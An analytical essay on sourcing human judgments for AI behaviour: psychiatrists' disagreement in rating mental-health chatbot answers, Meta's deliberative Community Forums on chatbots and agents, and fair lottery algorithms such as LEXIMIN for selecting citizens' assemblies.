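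Jafari and colleagues report that raters disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Ratings of answers that might support suicidal thoughts lay 0.598 points from the three raters' average, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD. The difference is statistically significant but small, and disagreement was marginally higher, at 0.602, for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. The individual cases are better evidence, since seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm, where a bad answer could lead to a death.

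### Why the psychiatrists disagreed

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that did no active harm. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could drive someone away for good. C thought about how users differ in culture and in the support around them, which a chatbot can't know. C therefore gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A required only that the answer suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

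Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different but defensible clinical philosophies, and that more training would not remove the disagreement. The interviews support this on boundaries, but the scales may have caused some of the disagreement. A score of 2 for boundaries describes an answer that has no disclaimer and strays into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 describes one that clearly states the chatbot's role and recommends professional care. An answer that has no disclaimer, makes no diagnosis and sends the user to a doctor fits neither description. A and C may have scored such answers differently, and a better scale could have covered them.

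The paper's account of C also conflicts with the study's own scale. C's high harm scores are presented as evidence that C saw the most danger, but a 5 means no foreseeable harm. On that scale, C rated the answers safer than the other two raters did, and less adequate in empathy and boundaries. If C read the scale backwards, part of the disagreement is measurement error.

HealthBench also gives some reason for caution about using clinical philosophies as a general explanation, because the individual doctor accounted for so little of the variation there. However, those doctors answered a narrow yes-or-no question, while the psychiatrists rated answers on a five-point scale. A difference in philosophy that matters only in certain cases would also be part of HealthBench's large unexplained variation. The HealthBench doctors may therefore have had differences like those between A, B and C that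 the format hid.

### What three raters and their average can show

Three psychiatrists are enough to show that qualified people can prepare together, rate the same answers and still disagree widely, but too few to show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists. The three also differed in specialty and had between 4 and 13 years of experience, so it is hard to be sure that philosophy divided them. The paper's margins of error are narrow, but they presumably show how much the results would vary with different answers, not with different psychiatrists.

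The usual remedy for disagreement is to average the ratings. Suppose psychiatrist A gives an answer a 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it a 2. The average is 3, which on the study's scale describes an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist thinks that description fits. A model trained on such averages would learn a standard that nobody on the panel recommended.

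A larger panel would solve only part of the problem. If other psychiatrists vary as these three do, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters as

k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC].

For boundaries this gives 0.22 with three raters and 0.75 with 32, which is excellent by the same rule of thumb. A second panel of 32 would then produce nearly the same averages. In Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, Jafari says it makes no difference whether a developer has 3 experts or 1,000, because the average still isn't the truth. She is right that a stable average can describe a view nobody holds. But if the developer keeps the individual ratings, a large, well-drawn panel can also usefully show how a profession divides. Stanford also reports that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, whose ratings of safety, empathy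 and correctness were almost evenly split. These psychiatrists were attending a talk about expert disagreement, so they were not a random sample, but the result makes it less likely that the original three were unusual.

Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers publish reliability figures, ask experts to state their outlook before they start, and keep ratings from different outlooks separate. They also recommend that people review the answers on which experts disagree most. These are good suggestions, but someone still has to decide which outlook a general-purpose chatbot should follow, and training in psychiatry doesn't qualify a person to make that decision for everyone else.

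### Whether expertise extends to values

Experts can be hard to imitate on any question that calls for judgment. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, reproduce the scores that nine specialists in language technology and IT had given to business proposals. After they adjusted the model towards each expert, it predicted the exact score for technical validity about 36% of the time, but for innovativeness only 4%. Also giving it the expert's written criteria made it less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts may rely on things they can't put into words, or their later explanations may not match how they reached their scores. The same doubt applies to the psychiatrists' interviews.

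The experts were not very consistent with themselves either. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, and the rest had moved by one point. This is weak evidence, because 37.5% is three out of eight and the sample may have been as small as eight scores. Lin and colleagues also tested only one model on one kind of task, judging whether a product is innovative, which is not a moral question.

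Moral philosophers are the obvious experts on moral questions. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared more than 300 professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. Participants judged hypothetical cases, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, or pushing a man in front of it to stop it. The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also changed which general principles the philosophers said they accepted afterwards. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants stop and think before answering. This didn't reduce the effect, and philosophers who claimed expertise on those issues were no less affected.

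The philosopher Regina Rini objects, in *How Not to Test for Philosophical Expertise* (2015), that philosophers already know these cases well and other people don't, so the two groups were doing different tasks. Stability is also only one part of good judgment. Philosophers may still be better at spotting a contradiction between two statements or finding a case that a rule handles badly. The experiments give a laboratory little reason to weight a philosopher's vote more heavily than anyone else's, but they don't show that it should stop asking philosophers for arguments. They also give it a reason to show each rater, expert or not, the statements in a different random order.

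AI experts are another kind of candidate for these panels, and their views on AI differ greatly from the public's. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 5,410 American adults with 1,013 experts. Pew drew the experts from U.S. residents who were authors or presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. On AI's growing use in daily life, 47% of experts were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public.

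The experts may be more hopeful because they know more, or because hopeful people choose careers in AI and benefit from its success. The survey can't separate these explanations. Its expert sample also leaves out people who use AI every day at work but don't speak at conferences, and its results represent only the experts who responded. The results depended on the mix of experts, since 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. On some questions, experts and the public gave almost the same answers. For instance, 57% of experts and 55% of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. But a laboratory that asked AI researchers to rate how far people should rely on chatbots would probably get more favourable answers than it would from the public.

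### Signs that expertise does not settle the question

Before deciding that experts disagree about values, a laboratory should check that they are judging the same thing. It can add details about the patient, fix gaps in the rating scale and have each expert rate some answers twice. If doctors know the patient's age, the dose and the other medicines, and still disagree about whether the chatbot should answer, more medical information probably won't resolve the disagreement.

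It also helps to ask the experts what would change their minds. A doctor who thinks a dose is unsafe can name a trial or guideline that would persuade her otherwise. Psychiatrist B was describing a different kind of judgment when B said, "There's no blood test for a good response". Research on whether disclaimers drive people away could narrow the dispute between A and C, but it couldn't establish how many lost users are worth one user who is less confused about what a chatbot is.

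Another sign is that the verdict changes when the developer replaces one qualified expert with another who has a different outlook. This may not be visible if the developer dropped dissenters during screening or published only averages, so it matters how many candidates the developer removed and why.

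## How deliberative polls recruit and test a random sample

When experts disagree because their values differ, a laboratory can ask the public instead, but an ordinary survey works poorly if the subject is unfamiliar. Most people have little reason to study a policy they can't affect, which political scientists call rational ignorance. Some invent an opinion when asked, and many get their information only from sources they already agree with. A deliberative poll is an attempt to find out what people would think if they had a good opportunity to consider the question. The political scientist James Fishkin, who now directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the method in the late 1980s. According to the news site Democracy Technologies, organisers have since used it in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

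### The procedure

Organisers begin with a sampling frame, the list from which they draw people. Randomly generated telephone numbers reach anyone who has a phone and answers calls from strangers. A list of home addresses also reaches people who ignore such calls, but misses those without a fixed address. Organisers can also use a probability-based survey panel, whose members a polling firm drew at random from such a list and recruited to answer surveys regularly. In each case the organisers or the polling firm choose whom to approach, so campaigners and enthusiasts can't fill the places by signing up first, as they can with an open call. They can still be overrepresented in an opt-in panel, whose members signed themselves up, even if the polling firm later picks a balanced group from it.

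The people in the sample then answer a first questionnaire, before they read about or discuss the topic. It records their initial opinions, including those of people who later decline to take part in the deliberation.

Organisers then invite the people in the sample. A weekend of discussion appeals most to people who like politics and have free time, so organisers usually pay participants and cover their costs. Meta, which has run several deliberative polls with the Lab, says it helps participants with technology, an internet connection and childcare where they need it. This help brings in people who couldn't otherwise take part, but it does less to attract those who distrust the organisers or find the subject dull.

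People who accept the invitation receive a briefing that sets out the proposals with arguments for and against each. An advisory committee checks it for balance. The briefing is meant to correct ignorance and one-sided reading, and it gives people who knew nothing about the proposals something to say.

Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, 8 to 10 people in Meta's case. A moderator keeps confident speakers from dominating. On the Lab's online platform, software moderates by running the queue of speakers, prompting people who have been silent and intervening when someone is uncivil. The groups don't have to reach agreement, which reduces the pressure to conform.

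Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Participants can therefore ask about things the briefing left out and hear answers from more than one expert. Group discussions alternate with the expert sessions.

Finally, participants fill in a second questionnaire with the same questions about the proposals. A control group answers both questionnaires but does not take part in the event. If both groups change their minds by the same amount, the cause was probably something other than the event, such as the week's news.

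### What the first questionnaire can reveal

Suppose organisers interview 1,000 people about the statement "the AI should refuse to give medical advice", and 400 of them come to the event. Those 400 have the same mix of ages and education as the 600 who stay away, so comparing demographics reveals no problem. But in the first questionnaire, 40% of those who came had agreed with the statement, compared with 60% of those who stayed away. The panel therefore started 12 points below the full sample's 52%, which the organisers can detect only because they questioned all 1,000 people before the event.

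This comparison estimates v − m, the gap between people who take part and similar people who do not. It leaves out people who refused even the first questionnaire, and it covers only opinions before deliberation. Those who stayed away might have responded differently to the same briefing.

### America in One Room

The best-known American deliberative poll brought together registered voters from around the country for a long weekend in September 2019. The survey organisation NORC at the University of Chicago recruited them from AmeriSpeak, its probability-based panel, which it builds mainly from randomly selected home addresses. Because the target population was registered voters, the results do not represent unregistered adults.

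CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the Lab, reports that 523 people who would deliberate and a control group of 844 voters answered the first questionnaire a week before the event. The participants then discussed the economy, the environment, immigration, health care and foreign policy, and rated 47 proposals.

The organisers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each one, most Democrats and most Republicans gave ratings on opposite sides of a 0-to-10 scale, and at least 15% of each party chose the most extreme rating on its own side. These proposals are a hard test of whether discussion changes minds, because people who choose a 0 or a 10 usually have a firm opinion.

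*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021), the main paper on the experiment, reports that the deliberators' views on policy and their feelings about the other party became much less polarised. The control group answered the same questions, so that week's news is unlikely to explain the result. However, because the control group stayed at home, the comparison measures the effect of the whole weekend, including meeting friendly strangers from the other party, and cannot isolate the effect of hearing better arguments.

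The change in opinions also seems to have faded. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching resource on the experiment, describes the moderation as a short-run effect and asks students why participants eventually returned to their old views. Participants remained more likely to take part in civic life. If a laboratory collects ratings for training a model at the end of such a weekend, the raters might answer differently a year later.

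### Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots

Meta calls its deliberative polls Community Forums. Meta said in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) that it wanted to learn how people would like models to behave on nuanced topics. It held the forum online over a weekend in October 2023, with separate deliberations in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants considered 38 proposals. Many of these, such as "AI chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default", could go into a constitution as written.

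*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling firm YouGov recruited from its opt-in panels, whose members had already volunteered to answer surveys. YouGov interviewed 16,344 of them, and 5,476 said they were interested in the forum. It assigned 3,974 of these to the forum and 1,502 to the control group. In total, 1,545 people took part in the forum, 39% of those invited and about 9% of those interviewed, and 1,108 controls completed both questionnaires.

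Chang and colleagues state that the participants were highly representative and that the results generalise to each country's population. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they compare the participants only with a control group of people who had all said they were interested. That comparison cannot show how the interested third differed from the other two-thirds, the 10,868 people who turned the forum down. It would be more informative to compare the participants with those who declined, if their interviews covered the proposals, or with the 2,429 who accepted at first and then did not come.

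People who already liked chatbots may have been more willing to spend a weekend discussing them. Before the event, 60% to 64% of participants in each country had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, which seems high for October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

YouGov corrected the demographic imbalances by weighting. If 60% of a panel are graduates but 35% of the population are, each graduate's answers get a weight of 35/60 (about 0.58) and each non-graduate's get a weight of 65/40 (about 1.63). To weight on several traits, the firm adjusts for one trait at a time and repeats the cycle until the panel matches the population on all of them, a procedure called raking. YouGov raked on age, gender and education, and also on race in the United States. This corrects for prior chatbot use only to the extent that it correlates with those traits.

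The control group is more useful for checking whether the participants and controls began with similar opinions. Of 36 proposals, the two groups differed significantly on three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two in each country, so these differences are no cause for concern. In Germany, however, the groups differed on 13, far more than chance would explain. The largest gap there was on whether informed users should be able to use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. Controls rated this proposal 4.83 on average and participants 3.77, on a scale from 0 to 10.

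### How much opinions changed

To estimate the forum's effect on a rating, Chang and colleagues use a difference in differences:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before).

The formula assumes that, without the forum, both groups would have changed by the same amount. The results for one proposal show why this assumption matters. The proposal was that chatbots should use the user's past conversations to offer the best experience, even if the user is not informed.

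| Country | Participants before | Participants after | Change | Change among controls | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

The fourth column of figures is calculated from the others by subtraction. In Brazil, the controls hardly moved, so the forum probably caused almost all of the change. German participants moved nearly as far as Brazilian ones, but the German controls moved half as far as the German participants without any briefing or discussion, and the remaining effect is not statistically significant. In a before-and-after survey with no control group, the full 0.91 would have looked like an effect of the forum.

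Across all the proposals, the estimated effect was significant in seven cases in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States, or 30 of 144 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about seven. The forum clearly changed some opinions, but some of the 30 results are probably due to chance.

Germany's results deserve particular caution. In five of its eight significant cases, participants started with a significantly different average from the controls, and the gap then narrowed. On romantic relationships, for example, the participants' average rose from 3.77 to 4.31 while the controls' stayed near 4.8. Deliberation may have caused the rise, but if the participants' first average was unusually low by chance, it would probably have risen anyway (regression to the mean). Brazil's change on past conversations is more convincing, because participants started below the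 controls and moved further away.

The control group has another weakness. Of the people assigned to the forum, 61% did not attend, and the organisers sent the second questionnaire only to those who did. The participants are therefore the keener members of their group, while the controls include people who would not have attended. Surveying everyone assigned to the forum would have made the two groups more comparable.

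### What the participants decided

After the discussions, 47% to 62% of participants in each country opposed letting a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user. Support for letting it use them was 78% to 88% if the user was told and could read and delete the history. Participants remained divided on whether chatbots should be designed to be humanlike, with support ranging from 40% in Germany to 54% in Spain.

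Many opinions hardly changed. Both before and after the forum, more than two-thirds of participants in each country wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship rather than romance. The Lab regards such opinions as considered judgments too, because participants kept them after hearing opposing arguments. That is reasonable, but an opinion could also stay the same because the participant paid no attention that weekend.

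Participants knew more by the second questionnaire. In Germany, Spain and the United States, the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate rose by 16 to 21 points. On most proposals, fewer participants answered "don't know". In Germany, for instance, the share who said they didn't know whether chatbots made for amusement should prefer edgy answers to inoffensive ones fell from 19% to 5%. But even after the event, fewer than half in every country picked the accurate definition when asked how chatbots work.

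Their answers also do not form a consistent set of rules. In Brazil, 78% wanted chatbots trained to limit conversations to friendly companionship, while 64% thought users should be allowed to interact with chatbots in any way they like within the law, so at least 42% must have supported both. A developer that put every statement with majority support into a constitution would give the model two principles that conflict when a user flirts with it. Someone has to notice the conflict and ask the panel which principle should come first.

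### The later forums

The Lab has since run several more deliberative polls on AI.

| Date | Subject | Places | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Principles for chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | 1,108 |
| October 2024 | AI agents and personalisation | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | 1,033 |
| October 2025 | Regulation of automated decisions | United States; Colorado | 202; 52 | 273; 67 |
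| November 2025 | AI agents, with six companies | India, United States | 503 | Size not stated in the published summaries |
| November 2025 | AI wearables | India, United States | 550 | Yes, for the 319 American participants |

The October 2024 forum moved from chatbots to AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks for a user. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) explains that organisers recruited each country's sample independently, so the forum was in effect five deliberations, averaging fewer than 200 people each. They took place in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, which must have excluded many Indians and Nigerians who are comfortable only in other languages. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants and controls were balanced on demographic traits and attitudes to AI. It also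 calls the participants representative samples of each country's general population, although gender is the only trait it singles out. Meta's own list of forums also describes the 887 participants as a representative sample.

Participants considered 19 proposals in 2024. They supported agents that remember earlier conversations, as long as users opt in, and preferred agents adapted to their culture over standardised ones. They were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks without telling the user what they are doing.

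The forum with several companies, namely Meta, Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal, took place in November 2025. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to riskier uses if the user had to approve the final step. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they also wanted an agent to learn about a user's culture by asking rather than guessing from location or language. The Lab has announced a successor for 2026 with more companies.

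Meta's forum on AI wearables took place in the same month, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compared the forum's American participants with a control group. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the poll on regulation, which dealt with a Colorado law on algorithms used in areas such as housing, health care and employment. Only 52 participants came from Colorado, so the poll's results for the state are a rough indication at best.

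### What the companies did with the results

When Meta released the 2023 results, Broxmeyer (2024), a governance director at the company, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta was publishing them so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab later announced in *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* that Meta would disclose more about how it uses the results, and that the Lab would hold calls with past participants to tell them about Meta's response. This is close to the accountability Vandamme describes, in which an institution has to give reasons in public.

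The fullest disclosure so far is Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026. In it, Meta says the forum guided features that notify users about AI activity, the company's approach to what chatbots remember, and a decision to give AI agents a more neutral default setting. An earlier forum, on harassment in virtual reality, contributed to an automatic muting tool. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists findings but no resulting change.

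These are changes to products. Meta does not say that it trained a model on the participants' ratings, wrote them into a constitution, or altered a model's parameters because of them. The neutral default comes closest to a change in a model, but a company can achieve that with written instructions to an existing model. In their published comments on the 2025 forum, the other companies don't announce any change to a model either. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of areas the company was already focusing on. Unless a company says what it would have done without the forum, outsiders can't tell whether the forum changed a decision or supplied a good reason for one already made.

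### Whether a panel that has deliberated still resembles the public

A common objection to deliberative polls is that the organisers recruit people who resemble the public and then spend a weekend making them different from it. Meta's participants knew more about AI afterwards, and more of them had used it. Among the Americans, the share who had tried ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60% to 71%. In Turkey in 2024, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%.

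Fishkin answers that the final ratings are evidence for a hypothetical claim about what the public would think under good conditions for considering the issue, not a description of current opinion. On this view, the panel's opinions would be expected to differ from the public's, since the event is held because people have not yet thought much about the subject. Organisers can check part of the hypothetical claim by giving a second random sample the same briefing and seeing whether it reaches similar conclusions.

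This reply is stronger for some uses of the ratings than for others. Before the weekend forum, 34% of American participants wanted a chatbot to remind users with every answer that it is a bot. Afterwards only 19% did, and more people preferred occasional reminders or a single notice at registration. If the developer follows the final ratings, millions of users who did not attend the forum will get fewer reminders than many of them may want. Participants may have changed their minds because they now understood what a chatbot is. If so, other users still need the reminders, even though the participants no longer did.

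A developer should therefore keep both sets of ratings. The first questionnaire better predicts how users will react to a chatbot, while the second better shows which rules people accept after hearing the objections. When the two differ widely, the developer could try explaining the reasons to users before applying the panel's view. If America in One Room is typical, many participants will drift back towards their first answers, and a follow-up questionnaire some months later would show how many.

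### Whether the briefing steers the result

The other main objection is that the people who write the briefing can influence what participants conclude through their choice of proposals, arguments and experts. In 2023 Meta sponsored the forum and chose the four countries, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, says it designed and delivered the event. The share of participants who thought AI has a positive impact then rose by 4 to 9 points in all four countries, a result that would suit a sponsor that sells AI products. Chang and colleagues don't compare these figures with the controls, so the forum may not have caused the whole rise.

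Defenders can point to the poll's safeguards and to results that are awkward for an AI company, which together are good evidence against crude manipulation. An advisory committee vetted the material, each proposal came with arguments on both sides, and participants put their own questions to experts who disagreed with each other. The share of participants who believed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by about 11 points in Spain and 12 in the United States. Opposition also grew to chatbots that use past conversations without the user's knowledge, a practice that could benefit a company.

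Subtler influence is still possible. The advisory committee that checked the briefing also supplied many of the experts, so an argument its members overlooked could be missing from both the briefing and the experts' contributions. Some proposals were also worded as if a benefit were certain. For example, participants rated whether chatbots should use past conversations "to offer the best user experience", not whether companies should keep and analyse private conversations. The choice of topics matters too. As Farrell complained about OpenAI's call for experiments, a company can invite the public to decide how a chatbot should talk without asking whether it should be released.

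Summaries can also add interpretation. Meta says of the 2024 forum that the public in the five countries broadly supports a vision of personalised AI, while the centre that houses the Lab gives more weight to consent, privacy and unease about agents that act unseen. Both accounts fit the findings. Meta's AI experts have also begun to work with the Lab on using AI to summarise discussions as they happen, which could give the sponsor a say in what counts as a theme. But Meta is also supporting independent researchers who will evaluate the data, and they can check such summaries if they have access to the transcripts.

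A control group can show that the event changed people's minds, but not whether good arguments or a slanted briefing changed them. Organisers could find out more by asking two committees with different outlooks to write separate briefings and randomly assigning each participant to one of them. If both halves reach similar conclusions, the briefing probably matters little. The 2023 forum had roughly 400 participants in each of Germany, Spain and the United States, which was enough to try this, although the test would have detected only fairly large differences.

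## Drawing a panel by lot from volunteers

Meta's forum admitted the people who turned up, and YouGov corrected the balance afterwards by weighting. Organisers of a citizens' assembly, a mini-public that usually ends by making recommendations, correct the balance beforehand with two lotteries. The first picks thousands of people to invite, and the second fills the seats, under quotas, from those who accept. Usually 2% to 5% of those invited respond, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021), so the pool is a small and unusual part of the public before the second lottery begins.

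### Zhang's assembly on AI

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, held a US national assembly of this kind on AI in October 2023 with the Center for New Democratic Processes, according to Brookings. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview from before the event, Zhang said she planned to send a survey to a large random sample of American adults, asking whether they wanted to take part. An algorithm would then choose among the volunteers, balancing equal chances of selection against representativeness on traits such as gender, race and region. Members would receive a stipend for 40 hours' work, and help with internet access, laptops and childcare.

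*Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes a panel of forty people from 21 states who met by video over eight days. They heard from eight computer scientists and ethicists, and discussed AI systems that use search histories, health records, images of faces and administrative data. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to determine who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. At the end, nearly all said they knew enough to tell someone what AI is.

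Zhang describes the members as randomly selected from the adult population. If recruitment followed the plan, that is true of the people who received the survey, but the members also had to volunteer for 40 hours of meetings. The assembly was also small, and even a perfect random sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so it can show a large majority but not a narrow one.

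### Choosing towns before people

The list that organisers can use for random invitations depends on the country. The Nordic countries have central population registers. Organisers in Britain and the United States use postal lists, which underrepresent rural areas and households that don't speak English, among others. In Germany each municipality keeps its own register, and organisers have to apply to each one.

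*City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) uses the German assembly on nutrition as its example. The organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters to residents of no more than 80 municipalities and give everyone in the country the same chance of receiving one. Survey researchers usually do this by selecting municipalities, with larger ones more likely to be chosen, and sampling the same number of people in each. With 80 municipalities, that would mean 250 letters per municipality. But some German municipalities have fewer than 250 inhabitants (the smallest has nine), and many are reluctant to let organisers contact more than about 10% of their residents, for privacy reasons.

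Suppose organisers send 20,000 letters in a country of 80 million people, so each person should have a 1 in 4,000 chance of getting one. A village of 1,000 should then receive a quarter of a letter on average. If the organisers could send 250 letters there, they would include the village in one draw in 1,000. If they can send only 100, they have to include it in one draw in 400 to give its residents the same chance. Including small places more often uses up the limit of 80 municipalities. German organisers had therefore been giving up the exact number of letters and the limit on municipalities.

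Gölz and colleagues show that organisers can usually meet all these conditions. Their simplest method, GREEDYEQUAL, works through the municipalities from smallest to largest. It aims to give each selected municipality an equal share of the letters, but caps each at its maximum and passes the remainder on to larger ones. Under mild assumptions, it uses at most two more municipalities than the minimum. On data from the nutrition assembly, it never sent more letters to a smaller municipality than to a larger one in the same draw, which should make the result easy to defend.

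### Quotas and selection probabilities

Once the pool exists, the organisers know its size n, the number of seats k and the recorded traits of each volunteer. For every trait f, such as education, and every value v of that trait, such as "graduate", they set a lower quota ℓ(f, v) and an upper quota u(f, v). A feasible panel is a set of k volunteers that satisfies

ℓ(f, v) ≤ number of members with value v for trait f ≤ u(f, v), for every f and v.

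A selection algorithm gives each feasible panel P a probability λ(P), and these probabilities add up to 1. A volunteer's selection probability is the total for all the panels that include him or her:

π(i) = the sum of λ(P) over all feasible panels P that contain volunteer i.

Every panel has k members, so the selection probabilities of all the volunteers add up to k, and their average is k/n.

The laboratory with 400 volunteers and 100 seats could hold a simple lottery, which would give everyone a 25% chance. Because 240 of the volunteers are graduates, the panel would have about 60 graduates on average, instead of the 35 it needs to match the country. A panel with only 35 would be almost six standard deviations below that average, so the laboratory would be very unlikely to draw one even if it repeated the lottery many times.

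If the laboratory instead sets quotas of exactly 35 graduates and 65 non-graduates, and education is the only trait with a quota, it can hold a separate lottery for each group. Each graduate's chance of selection is then 35/240, or 14.6%, and each non-graduate's is 65/160, or 40.6%. Allowing between 33 and 37 graduates barely narrows this gap, since even with 37 the chances are 15.4% and 39.4%.

No lottery can give everyone an equal chance under these quotas. If all 400 people had a 25% chance of selection, panels would average 60 graduates over many draws, but the quotas require every panel to have 35. Equal chances are possible only if the quotas allow the same mix as the pool, and organisers set quotas to get a different mix.

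*Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) gives the example of a panel on climate change. If 18% of the public is not very concerned about climate change, but only 50 of 1,000 volunteers (5%) feel that way, a simple lottery for 100 seats would select about five of them. A quota of at least 16 seats gives those 50 volunteers an average chance of selection of at least 32%, compared with less than 9% for everyone else. People who think a fair lottery treats all volunteers alike may object, but without the quota, the panel would have hardly any of the people who are least concerned.

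### How LEXIMIN divides the chances

When quotas cover only one trait, they fix each group's average chance of selection, and a separate lottery within each group gives every member that same chance. Real assemblies set quotas for four to eight traits at once, and the selection method then makes a large difference to each person's chance. Older programs picked members one at a time, at random from the volunteers who seemed unlikely to make a quota impossible to meet later. This method could find a panel that met every quota, which is a hard computing problem in itself, but it didn't control each volunteer's chance of selection.

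The LEXIMIN algorithm of Flanigan and colleagues works out the chances first and draws afterwards. Its aim is to make the lowest selection probability as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. The difficulty is the number of panels, since there are more ways to choose 100 people from 1,000 than anyone could list. Fortunately, a theorem in geometry guarantees that some fairest lottery uses only a small number of them, and the algorithm finds such a set as follows:

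1. It starts with a few feasible panels.
2. It finds the probabilities for these panels that give the fairest selection probabilities.
3. It searches all feasible panels for the one that would improve fairness most, using integer programming, a standard method for yes-or-no choices under constraints.
4. It adds that panel to the set and returns to step 2. When the best candidate is already in the set, no other panel can help.
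5. It draws one panel from the set, using the final probabilities.

Suppose a panel of two, drawn from six volunteers, must have one graduate and one non-graduate, and one person under 40 and one over. Ana and Ben are young graduates, Carl and Dora are older non-graduates, Emma is an older graduate, and Finn is a young non-graduate. Of the 15 possible pairs, five meet both requirements: Ana or Ben with Carl or Dora, and Emma with Finn. The algorithm might start with Ana and Carl, which leaves the other four people with no chance of selection. It adds Ben and Dora, then Emma and Finn. If each of these three pairs has a probability of 1/3, everyone has a 1/3 chance of selection. This equals the average, 2/6, so the algorithm stops.

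Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY on the volunteer pools of ten real assemblies. LEGACY, which picks panel members one at a time, is the program that the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation, previously used.

| Organisation | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (a) | 312 | 35 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% |
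| Sortition Foundation (b) | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | at most 0.17% | 4.0% |
| Sortition Foundation (c) | 161 | 44 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| Sortition Foundation (d) | 404 | 40 | 9.9% | at most 0.11% | 4.7% |
| Sortition Foundation (e) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
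| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| of by for* | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |

In nine of the ten pools, LEGACY gave at least one volunteer almost no chance of selection, although the quotas did not require it. In the median pool, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than the least likely volunteer had under LEXIMIN.

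The people LEGACY was least likely to select tended to have many traits that were overrepresented in the pool. To measure this, the researchers divided each trait's share of the pool by its share of the panel, and multiplied the results for each volunteer. In the laboratory's pool, being a graduate contributes 60/35, or 1.7, and somebody with three such traits would score about 5. Volunteers with the highest scores consistently had some of the lowest chances of selection. A greater readiness to volunteer could not fully offset the lowest chances, which were typically less than a hundredth of the average under LEGACY. When 2% to 5% of invited people accept, nobody can be a hundred times more likely than average to do so.

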